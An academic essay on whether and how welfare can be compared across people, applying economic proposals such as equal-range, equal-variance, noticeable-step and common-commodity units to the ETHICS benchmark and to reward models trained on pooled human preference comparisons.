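1. If "rational" only means informed and consistent, the principle is false. Olga might think so little of a banker's tastes that, if she had them, she would want them to go unsatisfied.
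2. We could add that a rational person always ranks a life at least as high as another if it is at least as good. Whenever two rational people have opposite preferences about a pair of lives, the lives then become incomparable. In a country of even medium size, somebody will disagree about almost any pair. One person who thought education was bad for people could prevent us from saying that an educated life was better than an otherwise similar one.
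3. We could require rational preferences to match the facts about who is better off exactly. Everyone would then agree, but the account would be circular, because preferences were supposed to explain those facts.

This trilemma doesn't rule out an estimator of pleasantness, because someone who equates welfare with pleasure can compare people in other ways, such as by the similarity of their brain states. On that view, annotators' rankings are fallible evidence about who is better off, and a comparison isn't true merely because most annotators agree with it.

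### The typical person

ETHICS avoids the disagreement between Olga and Neil by telling workers to rank scenarios as a typical person from the US would. Both scenarios in a pair are about the same imaginary person, so workers aren't asked to compare one person with another. Somebody compares Ann and Ben later, by entering their situations into the model and treating the typical American's scores as theirs. Robbins's opponents made a similar substitution when they assumed that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction.

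Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the text of a scenario contains all the information needed to predict the label. That is reasonable for a benchmark of clear-cut cases, but a short description leaves out differences between real people. Suppose a company can hold either a party with a loud band or a quiet lunch. Most employees would gain 3 points from the party, but some have a hearing condition that makes loud music painful, and they would lose 4. Everyone would gain 1 point from the lunch. Assume these points are cardinal and comparable. If the model is given only the description "My company held a party with a live band", it gives everyone the typical score of 3.

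| Employees | Model's total for the party | True total for the party | Total for the lunch | Truly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, one with the condition | 6 | −1 | 2 | Lunch |
| 1,000, of whom 100 have the condition | 3,000 | 2,300 | 1,000 | Party |
| 1,000, of whom 400 have the condition | 3,000 | 200 | 1,000 | Lunch |

In the second row, the model is wrong about 100 people but still chooses the better event. A standard score can therefore work for a large group even if it is wrong about many individuals. But the total is right only if the standard is the average response, and "typical" suggests the most common one. In the third row, the most common response is still a gain of 3, but the average is only 0.2. The error is also likely to be large when a policy affects an unusual group, such as the patients of a hearing clinic.

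Without the hearing condition, the description treats Ben as a standard person. Adding it would help and would be a step towards Arrow's complete list of goods, but annotators with normal hearing would have to guess how painful the music is to him. Arrow raised this difficulty himself. His construction needs everybody to make the same comparison, but if your satisfaction depends on an inner quality that I lack, my judgement of it is partly a guess and may not match yours. Mongin and Pivato similarly doubt that one person can fully empathise with another. Alice can imagine having some of Cleopatra's characteristics, but presumably not all of them.

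Arrow also had doubts about reducing people to lists of qualities at all. He felt that it denied their individuality, though he wasn't sure he could defend that view. He said this feeling had made him reluctant to give up pure rankings.

There is a practical case for using standard scores in public policy. Health economists compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in a given state of health the same for everyone. They know that losing a finger is worse for a pianist than for most people, but a health service can't measure every patient's utility, and using the same weights for everyone also protects patients from officials who might favour some of them. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) adds that many policy questions need only rough comparisons, such as whether to spend public money on disaster relief, or whether to quarantine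 a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Scores based on a standard person are probably accurate enough for those questions.

The defence is weaker when the gains and losses are closer in size, because the choice of standard can then decide the result. Cost-benefit analysis often treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which Greaves and Lederman call a highly implausible way of smuggling in comparisons between people. Pivato asks what could justify applying one index of well-being to two people with "wildly different preferences and life-goals". D'Aspremont and Gevers state that their own theory relies on the planner's judgement, with each person's utility function "seen through the planner's eyes".

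It is harder to tell whose judgment a welfare estimator reflects. The ETHICS standard came from the workers' ideas of a typical American, but Hendrycks and colleagues collected their data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, so some workers may have been imagining a typical person from another country. A health service can publish its weights, and patients who think the weights undervalue their condition, such as hearing loss, can object. They can't do this with the trained network, because it has no list of weights for health conditions.

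## Which common units have been proposed, and do they agree?

If scoring everyone with one network doesn't supply a common unit, someone has to choose the unit. Most proposals equalize some feature of everyone's utility scale, such as the distance from worst to best, the spread of the scores, or the smallest change a person can notice. A more recent proposal is to find something outside people's preferences that could measure them all.

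Suppose Ann and Ben face four outcomes, w, x, y and z, and we have good evidence for a cardinal scale for each of them. The table sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, then gives the totals in three units. The last column assumes that Ann can distinguish 2 steps between her worst and best outcomes, while Ben can distinguish 20.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Total, equal range | Total, equal variance | Total, noticeable steps |
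|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2.38** | 2 |
| y | 0.1 | 0.98 | **1.08** | 2.22 | 19.8 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.02 | **20** |

All three units rank w last, but each ranks a different option first. Each person's preferences are the same in every column, so the units differ only in how they convert Ben's scale to Ann's. If Ben's whole range, from worst to best, counts as k times Ann's, then x has the largest total when k is below 0.92, y when it is between 0.92 and 5, and z when it is above 5. Equal range sets k to 1, equal variance to 0.85, and noticeable steps to 10.

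### From worst to best

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave the equal-range method its usual name. The method rescales each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to run from 0 to 1, then adds the rescaled utilities. They derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, mainly relaxing independence so that the social ranking could respond to the intensity of people's preferences.

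Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a shorter argument that starts from Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which leaves people's weights open. To fix the weights, they consider conflicts between two people when everyone else is indifferent. If Ann would gain 0.3 of her range and Ben would lose 0.3 of his, Karni and Weymark require society to be indifferent. With weights a and b, the total changes by 0.3a − 0.3b, which is zero only if the weights are equal.

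The derivation is valid, but the premise already treats 0.3 of Ann's range as equal to 0.3 of Ben's. Karni and Weymark call their measure of preference strength a normative judgment and accept, following Robbins, that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, avoid putting the comparison into a premise about preference strength. They imagine watching a planner choose for many different populations. The planner's choices reveal how much of Ann's chance of getting her best outcome, rather than her worst, the planner would give up to improve Ben's chance. Three conditions on this rate lead to equal range:

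1. The rate between Ann and Ben depends only on their own preferences, so the planner can't give someone extra weight for having unusual tastes.
2. Some outcomes are redundant, because everyone finds them exactly as good as some gamble over the other outcomes. If people change their minds about which gamble matches a redundant outcome, the rate stays the same.
3. The planner treats people symmetrically.

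The first condition makes each person's weight depend only on that person's preferences. The second, given enough variety in people's preferences, makes that weight constant, so the planner can't give people less weight for preferences it considers bad. The third makes all the weights equal. Börgers and Choo describe a possible planner and don't argue that planners should behave this way.

The main objection is that equal range ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose the four outcomes are meeting dates, and the choice could decide whether Ann keeps her job but makes almost no difference to Ben. Equal range would still stretch Ben's weak preferences to run from 0 to 1, like Ann's.

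It also lets irrelevant outcomes affect the choice. Suppose there is a fifth outcome, v, which Ann likes no better than w and which is as far below w for Ben as z is above it. Nobody would choose v, but it doubles Ben's range, so the differences between the other four outcomes count half as much on his scale. The totals for x, y and z become 1.5, 1.09 and 1, and the choice moves from y to x.

### Are two fully satisfied people equally well off?

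One way to keep the comparison from depending on the menu of options is to measure each person's range over everything they have ever conceived. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that anyone who identifies welfare with preference satisfaction has to compare people this way. Grilo (2026), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, published an AI-written summary of Hausman's article, and Hausman thought the summary accurate.

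Hausman examines the view that people are better off the more closely the world matches their preferences, whatever they feel. If preferences are unbounded, he thinks comparison is impossible because there is no top or bottom to measure from. If preferences are bounded and cardinal, and Ann and Ben each have the outcome they rank highest, then neither has an unsatisfied preference. Anyone who insists that Ben is still better off must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, perhaps pleasure. The same reasoning applies at the bottom. Two fixed points determine a cardinal scale, so the only comparison left is the one that sets everyone's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1.

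Earlier writers had defended this rule as fair, and critics had disputed that. Hausman's argument doesn't depend on the rule being fair, so he can accept many of the criticisms. Peter Hammond objected that the rule rewards greed. If a policy brings everyone to 90% of their maximum, an undemanding person might get a decent flat and a greedy one a mansion. Hausman agrees that this is unfair. He also concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss get lower scores, because their actual lives lie further below the top of their scales. He concludes that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, since that view permits only this method of comparison, which gives unacceptable answers.

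Hausman considers the objection that his rule is like a badly designed thermometer, which sets each liquid's freezing point to 0 and its boiling point to 1. At room temperature, water is about 0.2 of the way up its scale and ethanol about 0.7, but the ethanol isn't hotter. Hausman replies that it is hotter if "hot" means only position between freezing and boiling, and that chemists who use this scale need a better concept of heat. That reply seems right, but it shows that the rule is little help to someone who wants to add up welfare, because the quantity it correctly measures is one that hardly anyone wants to maximise.

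Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain*, reaches a similar verdict with a simpler case. John and another person each have their best option, but John is depressed and the other person is happy. The rule implies that they are equally well off and that John's depression is irrelevant to his welfare.

Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, disputes Hausman's claim that preferences can be compared only through this rule. Weintraub also questions whether a theory of welfare must be false if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons, because the same test could undermine other plausible theories of the good. If the second objection holds, welfare may still be preference satisfaction, even if comparisons between people are less informative than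 we hoped.

### An equal say

Two people can have the same range and very different scores in between. Ben sorts the four outcomes into two he likes and two he doesn't, whereas Ann loves x and cares little about the rest. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that scaling everyone's scores to the same range gives people like Ben too much influence. Their paper is mostly about how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories, but they expect the arguments to apply to comparisons between people too.

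They propose dividing each person's scores by the standard deviation of those scores, so that everyone's scores have the same variance. Ann's standard deviation over the four outcomes is 0.421 and Ben's is 0.495. Ben's scores therefore shrink relative to Ann's, which changes the choice from y to x.

The paper aims to give everyone an equal say, which it defines geometrically. With two options, each person is a point whose coordinates are their scores for the options. People on the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, are indifferent between the options and have no influence on the total. The further someone is from the diagonal, the more influence they have. A person with scores of 4 and 1 is three times as far from it as a person with scores of 3 and 4, so an equal say requires tripling the second person's scores. For any fixed number of options, the distance to the nearest point of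 indifference is proportional to the standard deviation of a person's scores.

This argument for equal variance depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports equal range. If it is the sum of the differences across options, the argument supports a third method, based on the average distance from a person's median score. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues grant that the straight-line measure isn't obviously correct. They also argue from voting power that a tiny increase in a person's weight should improve the group's decision, as that person judges it, by the same expected amount for everyone. If the improvement is measured in the rescaled scores, equal variance is the only method that achieves this.

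*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, written by a collaborator on this research, assesses it less favourably and concludes that "in a certain sense, this work failed". It also points out that every method of rescaling that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying, unless one person dictates the result. With the equal-range totals, for example, Ann could gain by pretending that y is worth 0 to her. The total for y would drop to 0.98, and x and z would tie for first place at 1. A coin toss between x and z is worth 0.5 to her, compared with the 0.1 she would have got from y.

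Another weakness of equal variance is that it depends on how many outcomes of each type are on the list. If x is split into two versions that differ only in the colour of a form, Ann scores both at 1 and Ben scores both at 0. With five outcomes on the list, her standard deviation rises to 0.475 and his falls to 0.485. The total for either version of x is now 2.11 and the total for y is 2.23, so y wins. Sharing x's original weight between the two versions would prevent this, but then somebody has to decide how much weight each outcome deserves.

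Cotton-Barratt and colleagues assign such weights. They reject rescaling afresh for each decision, partly because it leads to cycles. With only two options, rescaling makes everyone's preference equally strong, so the method becomes a majority vote, and majority votes can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead fix each person's scale once, across all the decisions that might arise, weighting each decision by how probable it was before any evidence came in. They admit that we would often have very little idea where a given option falls in such a distribution. That may be tolerable in a correct theory of comparison, but a researcher who wants to add up welfare scores needs actual numbers.

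### The smallest difference a person can notice

The oldest of these proposals comes from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". He suggested counting one just noticeable difference in pleasure as one unit of utility for everybody, an approach that doesn't depend on a list of outcomes. A just noticeable difference is the smallest difference a person can reliably detect, and psychologists usually define "reliably" as 75% of the time.

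Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, show that ordinary choices can reveal these steps. They use an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a drinker is indifferent between n grains and n + 1, for every n. But the drinker isn't indifferent between no sugar and two spoonfuls. Luce modelled such a person with a utility u and a threshold δ:

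the person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) > δ.

Relabelling u arbitrarily would change which differences exceed δ, so the choices determine how many steps of size δ separate any two options.

To get from individuals to society, Argenziano and Gilboa add one condition, Consistency. If a change affects only Ann, society prefers it exactly when she does. In particular, when she can't tell the difference, society has no preference either. They assume that society has a threshold of its own, δ₀. Now improve Ann's situation by exactly one of her steps. She is on the edge of noticing, so society must be on the edge of having a preference, and social utility must have risen by δ₀. The same holds for one of Ben's steps, however well off Ann is at the time. Between situations that are whole numbers of steps apart for everyone, social utility is therefore

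u₀ = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ)·uᵢ,

where c is a constant. The formula adds up everybody's noticeable steps. Neither addition nor equal treatment was an explicit assumption, which makes this a more impressive argument for a sum than one that starts by declaring two people's gains equal.

It gives a slightly different result for Ann and Ben than the table suggests. The theorem assumes that everyone could always be noticeably better or worse off, so the four outcomes here are points on longer scales. Outcome z beats x by 18 steps. But the move from y to z lowers Ann by 0.2 of a step and raises Ben by 0.4, and neither would notice. Each change moves social utility by no more than δ₀, and the two have opposite signs, so Consistency implies that society has no preference between y and z.

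The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had reached the same sum in 1975 from a different condition, that society prefers x to y if at least half of the people do and nobody prefers y. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this would approve taking a cent from one person, who wouldn't notice, to give another a noticeable benefit, which feels like deception. Ng answers that their sum would approve the same transfer if it had no other ill effects. He also explains that the two formulas are identical once the units match, though they call their result weighted utilitarianism and he calls his unweighted. They let the threshold differ between people and divide each person's utility by it, whereas he measures utility in noticeable steps from the start.

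Ng's more substantial point is that Consistency is compelling only if people care about nothing except their own consumption and the policy changes no public goods. Otherwise, a change to Ann's consumption could also affect Ben. Ng suggests holding other people's utility fixed instead of their consumption. The theorem then still holds, but data on purchases are no longer enough. Even in the simple case, he thinks that market data are usually too coarse to reveal noticeable steps and that researchers may need experiments.

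Argenziano and Gilboa argue for the unit on the grounds that it agrees with common moral judgements. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while other drivers may not. Somebody who is starving notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day wouldn't notice another dollar's worth. Comparing consumption rather than sums of money on paper avoids the problem that anyone who can read numbers prefers an extra cent.

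They also present the best-known counterexample. Two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary, must be divided between a connoisseur and a layperson. The connoisseur perceives many steps between the wines and the layperson hardly any, so the sum is highest when the connoisseur gets the better bottle. They reply that the layperson could learn to appreciate wine, so a model with several periods might give the layperson some of the good wine now.

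That reply explains why the wine case seems unfair, but it doesn't solve the earlier problem that people can notice a difference without caring much about it. Suppose Ann's scale runs from agony to relief and she can distinguish only two levels of pain, while Ben can distinguish twenty grades of comfort in a chair. Counting steps makes his range worth ten times hers. Training Ann to describe her pain more precisely would give it more weight without making it any worse.

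### One commodity for everyone

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, from August 2026, Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines don't single out a feature of people's scales to equalise. They begin with the question of what it would mean for two utilities to have the same unit at all. Their simplest example has two goods, and each person's utility is

u = v(x₂) + x₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the goods and v can differ from person to person. Economists call this form quasilinear. An extra t units of the first good always raise utility by t, for everyone, so the good works like a measuring stick that Ann and Ben share.

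A common unit can be any operation that comes in amounts, such as increasing everything a person consumes by some percentage, and needn't be a physical good. For the operation to serve as a unit for someone, they must always prefer more of it, and applying the same amount to two situations must never reverse their preference between the two. By this definition, people's utilities are comparable when the same operation serves as the unit for everyone. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner must add up people's utilities if the planner meets Arrow's other conditions, treats people symmetrically and uses only the comparisons that the shared unit supports.

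Under this definition, a common unit does not always exist. There is none if two people have identical preferences and one person's utility is the square of the other's. There is also none, whichever utilities are chosen, if people's interests conflict so completely that no change would benefit everyone.

They show that only a few kinds of sum qualify when preferences satisfy the axioms for gambles and the population is sufficiently varied. One kind adds von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities with positive weights, as Harsanyi did, and includes equal range as a special case. Another measures those utilities from the worst outcome and adds their logarithms, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities. The rest are mixtures of these two. This partly answers Weymark's complaint that the choice of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is arbitrary, because most other relabellings of them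 have no common unit.

It doesn't settle the weights, however, as Ann and Ben illustrate. Let the common commodity be a small amount of probability moved from w, the worst outcome for both, to a mixture of x and z. Both of them gain from any such move, so it can serve as their unit. But the mixture determines how their ranges compare:

| Mixture that receives the probability | Value of Ben's range in Ann's ranges (k) | Outcome with the largest total |
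|---|---|---|
| 40% x, 60% z | 0.67 | x |
| 50% x, 50% z | 1 | y |
| 90% x, 10% z | 9 | z |

In the last row, each unit of the commodity gives Ann nine times as large a share of her range as it gives Ben of his. If we count those two gains as equal, his range is worth nine times hers. Other mixtures would give any other positive exchange rate. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing among the possible units requires further economic or ethical considerations, and they do not claim that comparable utilities reflect what people actually feel. We can use their definition to identify a sum that has no coherent unit, but several coherent sums may remain.

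#### Why not use money?

They apply this test to a common practice in applied economics, adding up households' money-metric utilities. A household's money-metric utility is the least it would have to spend, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. These amounts are all in dollars, so they appear to share a common unit.

In Caradonna and Raines's example, three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2 spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first of two goods. Tax A falls on the first good and tax B on the second, and both raise the same revenue. A proportional increase in everything a household consumes can serve as a common unit. In that unit, the households' losses total 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, so A is better. With reference prices that make the first good twice as expensive as the second, the money-metric losses total 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B, so B is better.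 Caradonna and Raines call the money sum incoherent because no common unit could produce the three households' money-metric utilities.

The choice of reference prices can also change the ranking. If the second good is the one that costs twice as much, the same calculation gives losses of 1.21 for A and 1.44 for B, so A is now better by the money sum too, even though the households and taxes are the same. The proportional unit, however, has its own ethical content, because it counts a 1% loss equally for everyone. A dollar taken from the household with twice the income therefore counts half as much.

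Ng defends adding money on other grounds. Suppose a project gains the rich $8 million and costs the poor $5 million. He would accept it, even if the poor lose more utility than the rich gain, and leave redistribution to the tax system. If the rich then pay $7 million more in tax and the poor receive $6 million, both groups end up $1 million ahead. This is a good argument for separating efficiency from redistribution, if the redistribution happens. Ng isn't using dollars as units of welfare, though, and he accepts that setting the taxes still requires comparing people's utility.

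### Units hidden in learned scores

A developer can adopt one of these units unintentionally by fitting a separate scale for each person or giving the network the person's identity as an input. Bradley–Terry scores are in units of the noise in a person's choices, and standard training sets that noise to 1 for everyone. If Ann's true noise is s, her fitted scores are her utilities divided by s.

On the logistic curve, a just noticeable difference at the 75% level is s·ln 3, or about 1.1 times the noise. Every fitted gap of 1.1 is therefore one noticeable step, whoever gave the answers, and adding fitted scores across people amounts to adding noticeable steps. In the example, Ann's fitted scores would run from 0 to 2.2, meaning she picks x over w 90% of the time, and Ben's would run from 0 to 22. The sum would favour z.

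This is an inference from the formula, and Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem supports it only in part. The theorem has a sharp threshold where the logistic curve is smooth, but that difference does little harm. Raising the standard from 75% to 90% doubles everybody's step, so the ratio between Ann's and Ben's steps stays the same. (To get a sum that holds everywhere, and not just at whole numbers of steps, Argenziano and Gilboa would need Consistency at every such standard, along with further axioms.)

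A more serious gap is that the theorem is about people's ability to perceive changes in their own lives, whereas the noise in an annotator's answers can come from haste, boredom or a confusing sentence. Suppose distraction triples the noise in Ben's answers. His fitted range shrinks from 22 to 7.3, and y now has the largest total instead of z, although his life hasn't changed. Careful annotators would therefore have more influence over the sum than careless ones. If the annotators are judging other people's situations, as in ETHICS, their own ability to perceive differences isn't the relevant one.

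The inference also needs data in which people sometimes contradict themselves. When someone's answers are perfectly consistent, the range of the fitted scores depends on details of the training, so the unit isn't noticeability or anything else that could plausibly measure welfare. Even with ideal data, the theorem justifies the sum only for someone who accepts Consistency as an ethical principle, and training a network to predict choices doesn't commit anyone to that principle.

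Developers often standardise scores before combining them, as Whitfill and Slocum did with their labelers' stated payments. Standardising welfare scores gives each person equal variance over whatever situations they happened to judge. It also cancels the earlier noise unit, because dividing Ann's utilities by her noise divides their standard deviation by the same amount. Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 cancels that unit too, and gives each person equal range. With the same answers from Ann and Ben, a developer would therefore choose z if they added the raw scores, x if they standardised them first, and y if they rescaled them from 0 to 1.

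## How much welfare is lost when comparisons from many people are pooled?

To fit or rescale a separate scale for each person, developers need to know who gave which answers. Preference datasets often don't record this, so developers pool the answers of many anonymous annotators and fit one set of scores to all of them. Even if each person has a cardinal utility and a unit means the same for everybody, which earlier sections questioned, pooling can hide which option has the higher total utility.

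### An even split can hide a large gain

Suppose each person chooses once between y and y′, and everyone's answers follow the logistic curve with the same amount of noise. Half of all the answers favour y. Several very different populations would produce that result:

| Population | Share choosing y | Average gain from y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| 32.4% prefer y by 4, 67.6% prefer y′ by 1 | 50% | 0.62 |
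| 32.4% prefer y′ by 4, 67.6% prefer y by 1 | 50% | −0.62 |
| 31.6% prefer y by 100, 68.4% prefer y′ by 1 | 50% | 30.9 |

In the second row, people who prefer y by 4 choose it 98.2% of the time, and people who prefer y′ by 1 still choose y 26.9% of the time. The average is 0.324 × 98.2% + 0.676 × 26.9%, or 50%. Collecting more answers would only make the estimate of that 50% more precise.

The cause is that the curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 4 moves a person's choice rate 48 percentage points away from an even split, only about twice the 23 points for a preference of 1. If the link function were a straight line, so that a gap of g gave a choice rate of ½ + k·g, the pooled rate would be ½ plus k times the average gap, and the average gain could be calculated directly from it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*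 that, in general, pooled choice rates can't reliably identify the option with the higher total welfare unless the link is linear, even when there are only two options.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a case in which the pooled data favour the option with lower average utility. Seventy per cent of people prefer one option by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer the alternative by a larger amount, M. If M is 10, the first option wins 51.2% of the choices, so a reward model scores it above the alternative, although it lowers average utility by 2.3. If M is 1,000, the option still wins 51.2% of the choices, but the average loss is 299.3.

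### What the pooled scores rank

With more than two options, the standard reward model follows a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues set out this result for an idealised case with unlimited data, in which each option can take any score and both options in a comparison are drawn at random from the same pool. The fitted scores then rank the options by Borda score, an option's average chance of beating a random rival from the pool.

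The proof looks at what happens when training adjusts a single score. Raising the score of y raises the model's predicted win rate for y against every rival. The loss stops falling when the average prediction matches the average result, which means that

Borda(y) = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where r is the fitted score and σ is the logistic curve. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) whichever option y is, because every option faces the same pool of rivals. An option with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score. (Ernst Zermelo had the equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.)

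The ranking therefore depends on which rivals are in the pool, as it did for Ann and Ben. Suppose a company asks its staff about three outings. Sixty per cent rank them concert, picnic, lecture, and 40% rank them picnic, lecture, concert. The concert beats the picnic by 60% to 40%. But the picnic beats the lecture every time, while the concert beats it only 60% of the time, so the more often the lecture appears, the more the picnic's score rises relative to the concert's. Once lectures make up more than a fifth of the pool, the picnic scores higher.

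As shown earlier, adding scenarios to a consistent ranking changes only the spacing of the scores, but when people disagree, it can also change the order. Language models make this more likely because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase counts as a separate competing option. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many others close to them, though somebody has to decide when two options count as close.

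Many developers remove the disagreement before training by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The scores then follow a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority. The concert wins under this rule no matter how common lectures are. But a minority of 49% has no more influence than a minority of 1%, so the scores lose even the weak evidence of preference strength that the choice rates contained.

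### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda result assumes that every option can have its own score. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, which can produce a worse error. Suppose a model scores a week by its number of parties and free evenings, with one learned weight for each. For 60% of people, each party and each free evening adds 1 unit of welfare. For the other 40%, each party subtracts 1 unit and free evenings make no difference.

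| Week | Parties | Free evenings | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.81 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| d | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The training data contain comparisons among a, b and c only, and each person always picks the week they prefer. Every pair splits 60 to 40, and the best fit puts a gap of 0.27 both between a and b and between b and c. Weeks a and b differ by one party, so the model values a party at 0.27. Weeks b and c differ by a party and a free evening, but the gap is still 0.27, so the model values a free evening at zero. It then ranks c above d, although everybody prefers d.

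Nobody in this example compared c with d, but asking them to might not have helped. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 theorem that a linear reward model can reverse a unanimous preference even when that comparison is in the training data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why. When people disagree, large gaps between scores increase the loss because they make some people's answers very improbable under the model. This limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, training reduces the loss most by fitting comparisons that are common or involve big differences in features, so a unanimous comparison between two nearly identical options has little influence.

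The problem can persist with richer models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Changing the data is more promising. If comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, and the compared options are always the same distance apart in that space, a linear model respects unanimity under some further assumptions, though it can still go against majorities.

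Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, change the training and leave the data alone. Their method lets each option's score depart slightly from the linear formula, but penalises those departures. It also penalises the linear part for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, the resulting linear model committed 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model. This improvement is modest and concerns only how options are ordered. These theorems also don't show how often reversals happen in large reward models, which usually learn their features as well as the weights.

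### The worst case

Pooled comparisons can't always identify the best option, so researchers study how bad the chosen one could be. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the outcome the method picks, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, while a distortion of 3 means the outcome might provide only a third of the best achievable average.

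Gölz and colleagues calculate distortion for people whose utilities all lie between 0 and 1. Each person prefers x to y with probability σ(β·[u(x) − u(y)]), where β measures how reliably people pick the option they like better. When β is 5, someone choosing between an option with utility 1 and an option with utility 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

They prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

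(β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.00 when β is 10. The bad case resembles the even split between y and y′. With β at 5, suppose 2.5% of people have a utility of 1 for one special option and 0 for the rest, while the other 97.5% have a utility of 0.01 for every option except the special one, which they put at 0. Every comparison splits evenly, so nothing in the data singles out the special option, and a method can only guess. Yet its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

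A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best possible guarantee. It trains a language model, without fitting scores, so that its replies win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival model. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single reply can do that, so the model gives each of the three some of the time.

Reward learning, the usual method, first fits scores and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies. Developers normally penalise the language model for moving far from a reference model, which is the version they started from. This penalty matters a great deal to the results:

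| Method | Distortion without the penalty | Distortion with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Reward learning | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |

These approximations are for large β, and the entry "without limit" applies when the options in a pair are not drawn independently. (Gölz and colleagues put a hard limit on the distance from the reference model in place of the penalty, and show that the two are equivalent.)

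A numerical version of the argument shows how extreme the exponential case is. In this example, β is 10. One person in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for option b and 0 for a and c. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often (0.0245% of the time, against 0.0223% for a) because a few people strongly prefer it to c. If almost all the comparisons involve c, b therefore gets a higher score than a. If the reference model also hardly ever produces c, and the penalty keeps the trained model from producing it much more often, the choice is effectively between a and b. Training then favours b, even though a's average utility is about 500 times higher.

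For this to happen, c must be about 21,000 times as common in the comparison data as a or b, yet very rare in the model's own output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that such a mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the comparisons come from the reference model itself, the distortion of a version of reward learning that clips extreme scores grows only in proportion to β, as the best possible guarantee does. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make reward learning break down. That is a fair correction to the alarming entry in the table, though some distortion remains even with matching data.

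#### The comparison inside the bounds

All these bounds require everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Without a cap, the 30% who are against an option could each lose any amount, and no guarantee would be possible. Critics of equal-range scaling object that it ignores how much people have at stake. The cap is less demanding than equal-range scaling, because it allows someone's utilities to run only from 0 to 0.01. But the cap still requires a comparison between people, since nobody's stake can exceed a maximum that means the same for everyone.

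The shared floor matters too, because distortion is a ratio. If the best option has an average utility of 0.5 and the chosen one 0.25, the ratio is 2. Adding 1 to everybody's utilities leaves every gain and loss the same but changes the ratio to 1.5/1.25, or 1.2. These bounds therefore depend on where zero is set, even though a utilitarian can compare policies for a fixed population without a zero point.

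Everyone also has the same β, so one noticeable step for Ann counts as much as one for Ben, as in standard training. The "average utility" in this research is therefore an average of noticeable steps, unless we have another reason to believe everyone is equally noisy.

### What would recover the average?

Several methods avoid the impossibility result by adding an assumption about how people differ, or by collecting more from each person.

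#### Counting majorities correctly

Aouad and colleagues show that standard training gives the least weight to the people who care most or are surest, assuming that utilities are linear in a text's features and that the differences between paired texts follow a normal distribution. Training then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, in which a person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is their chance of choosing the first option. Someone who typically splits 75–25 between the two options gets a weight of about 0.19, and someone who typically splits 99–1 gets about 0.01.

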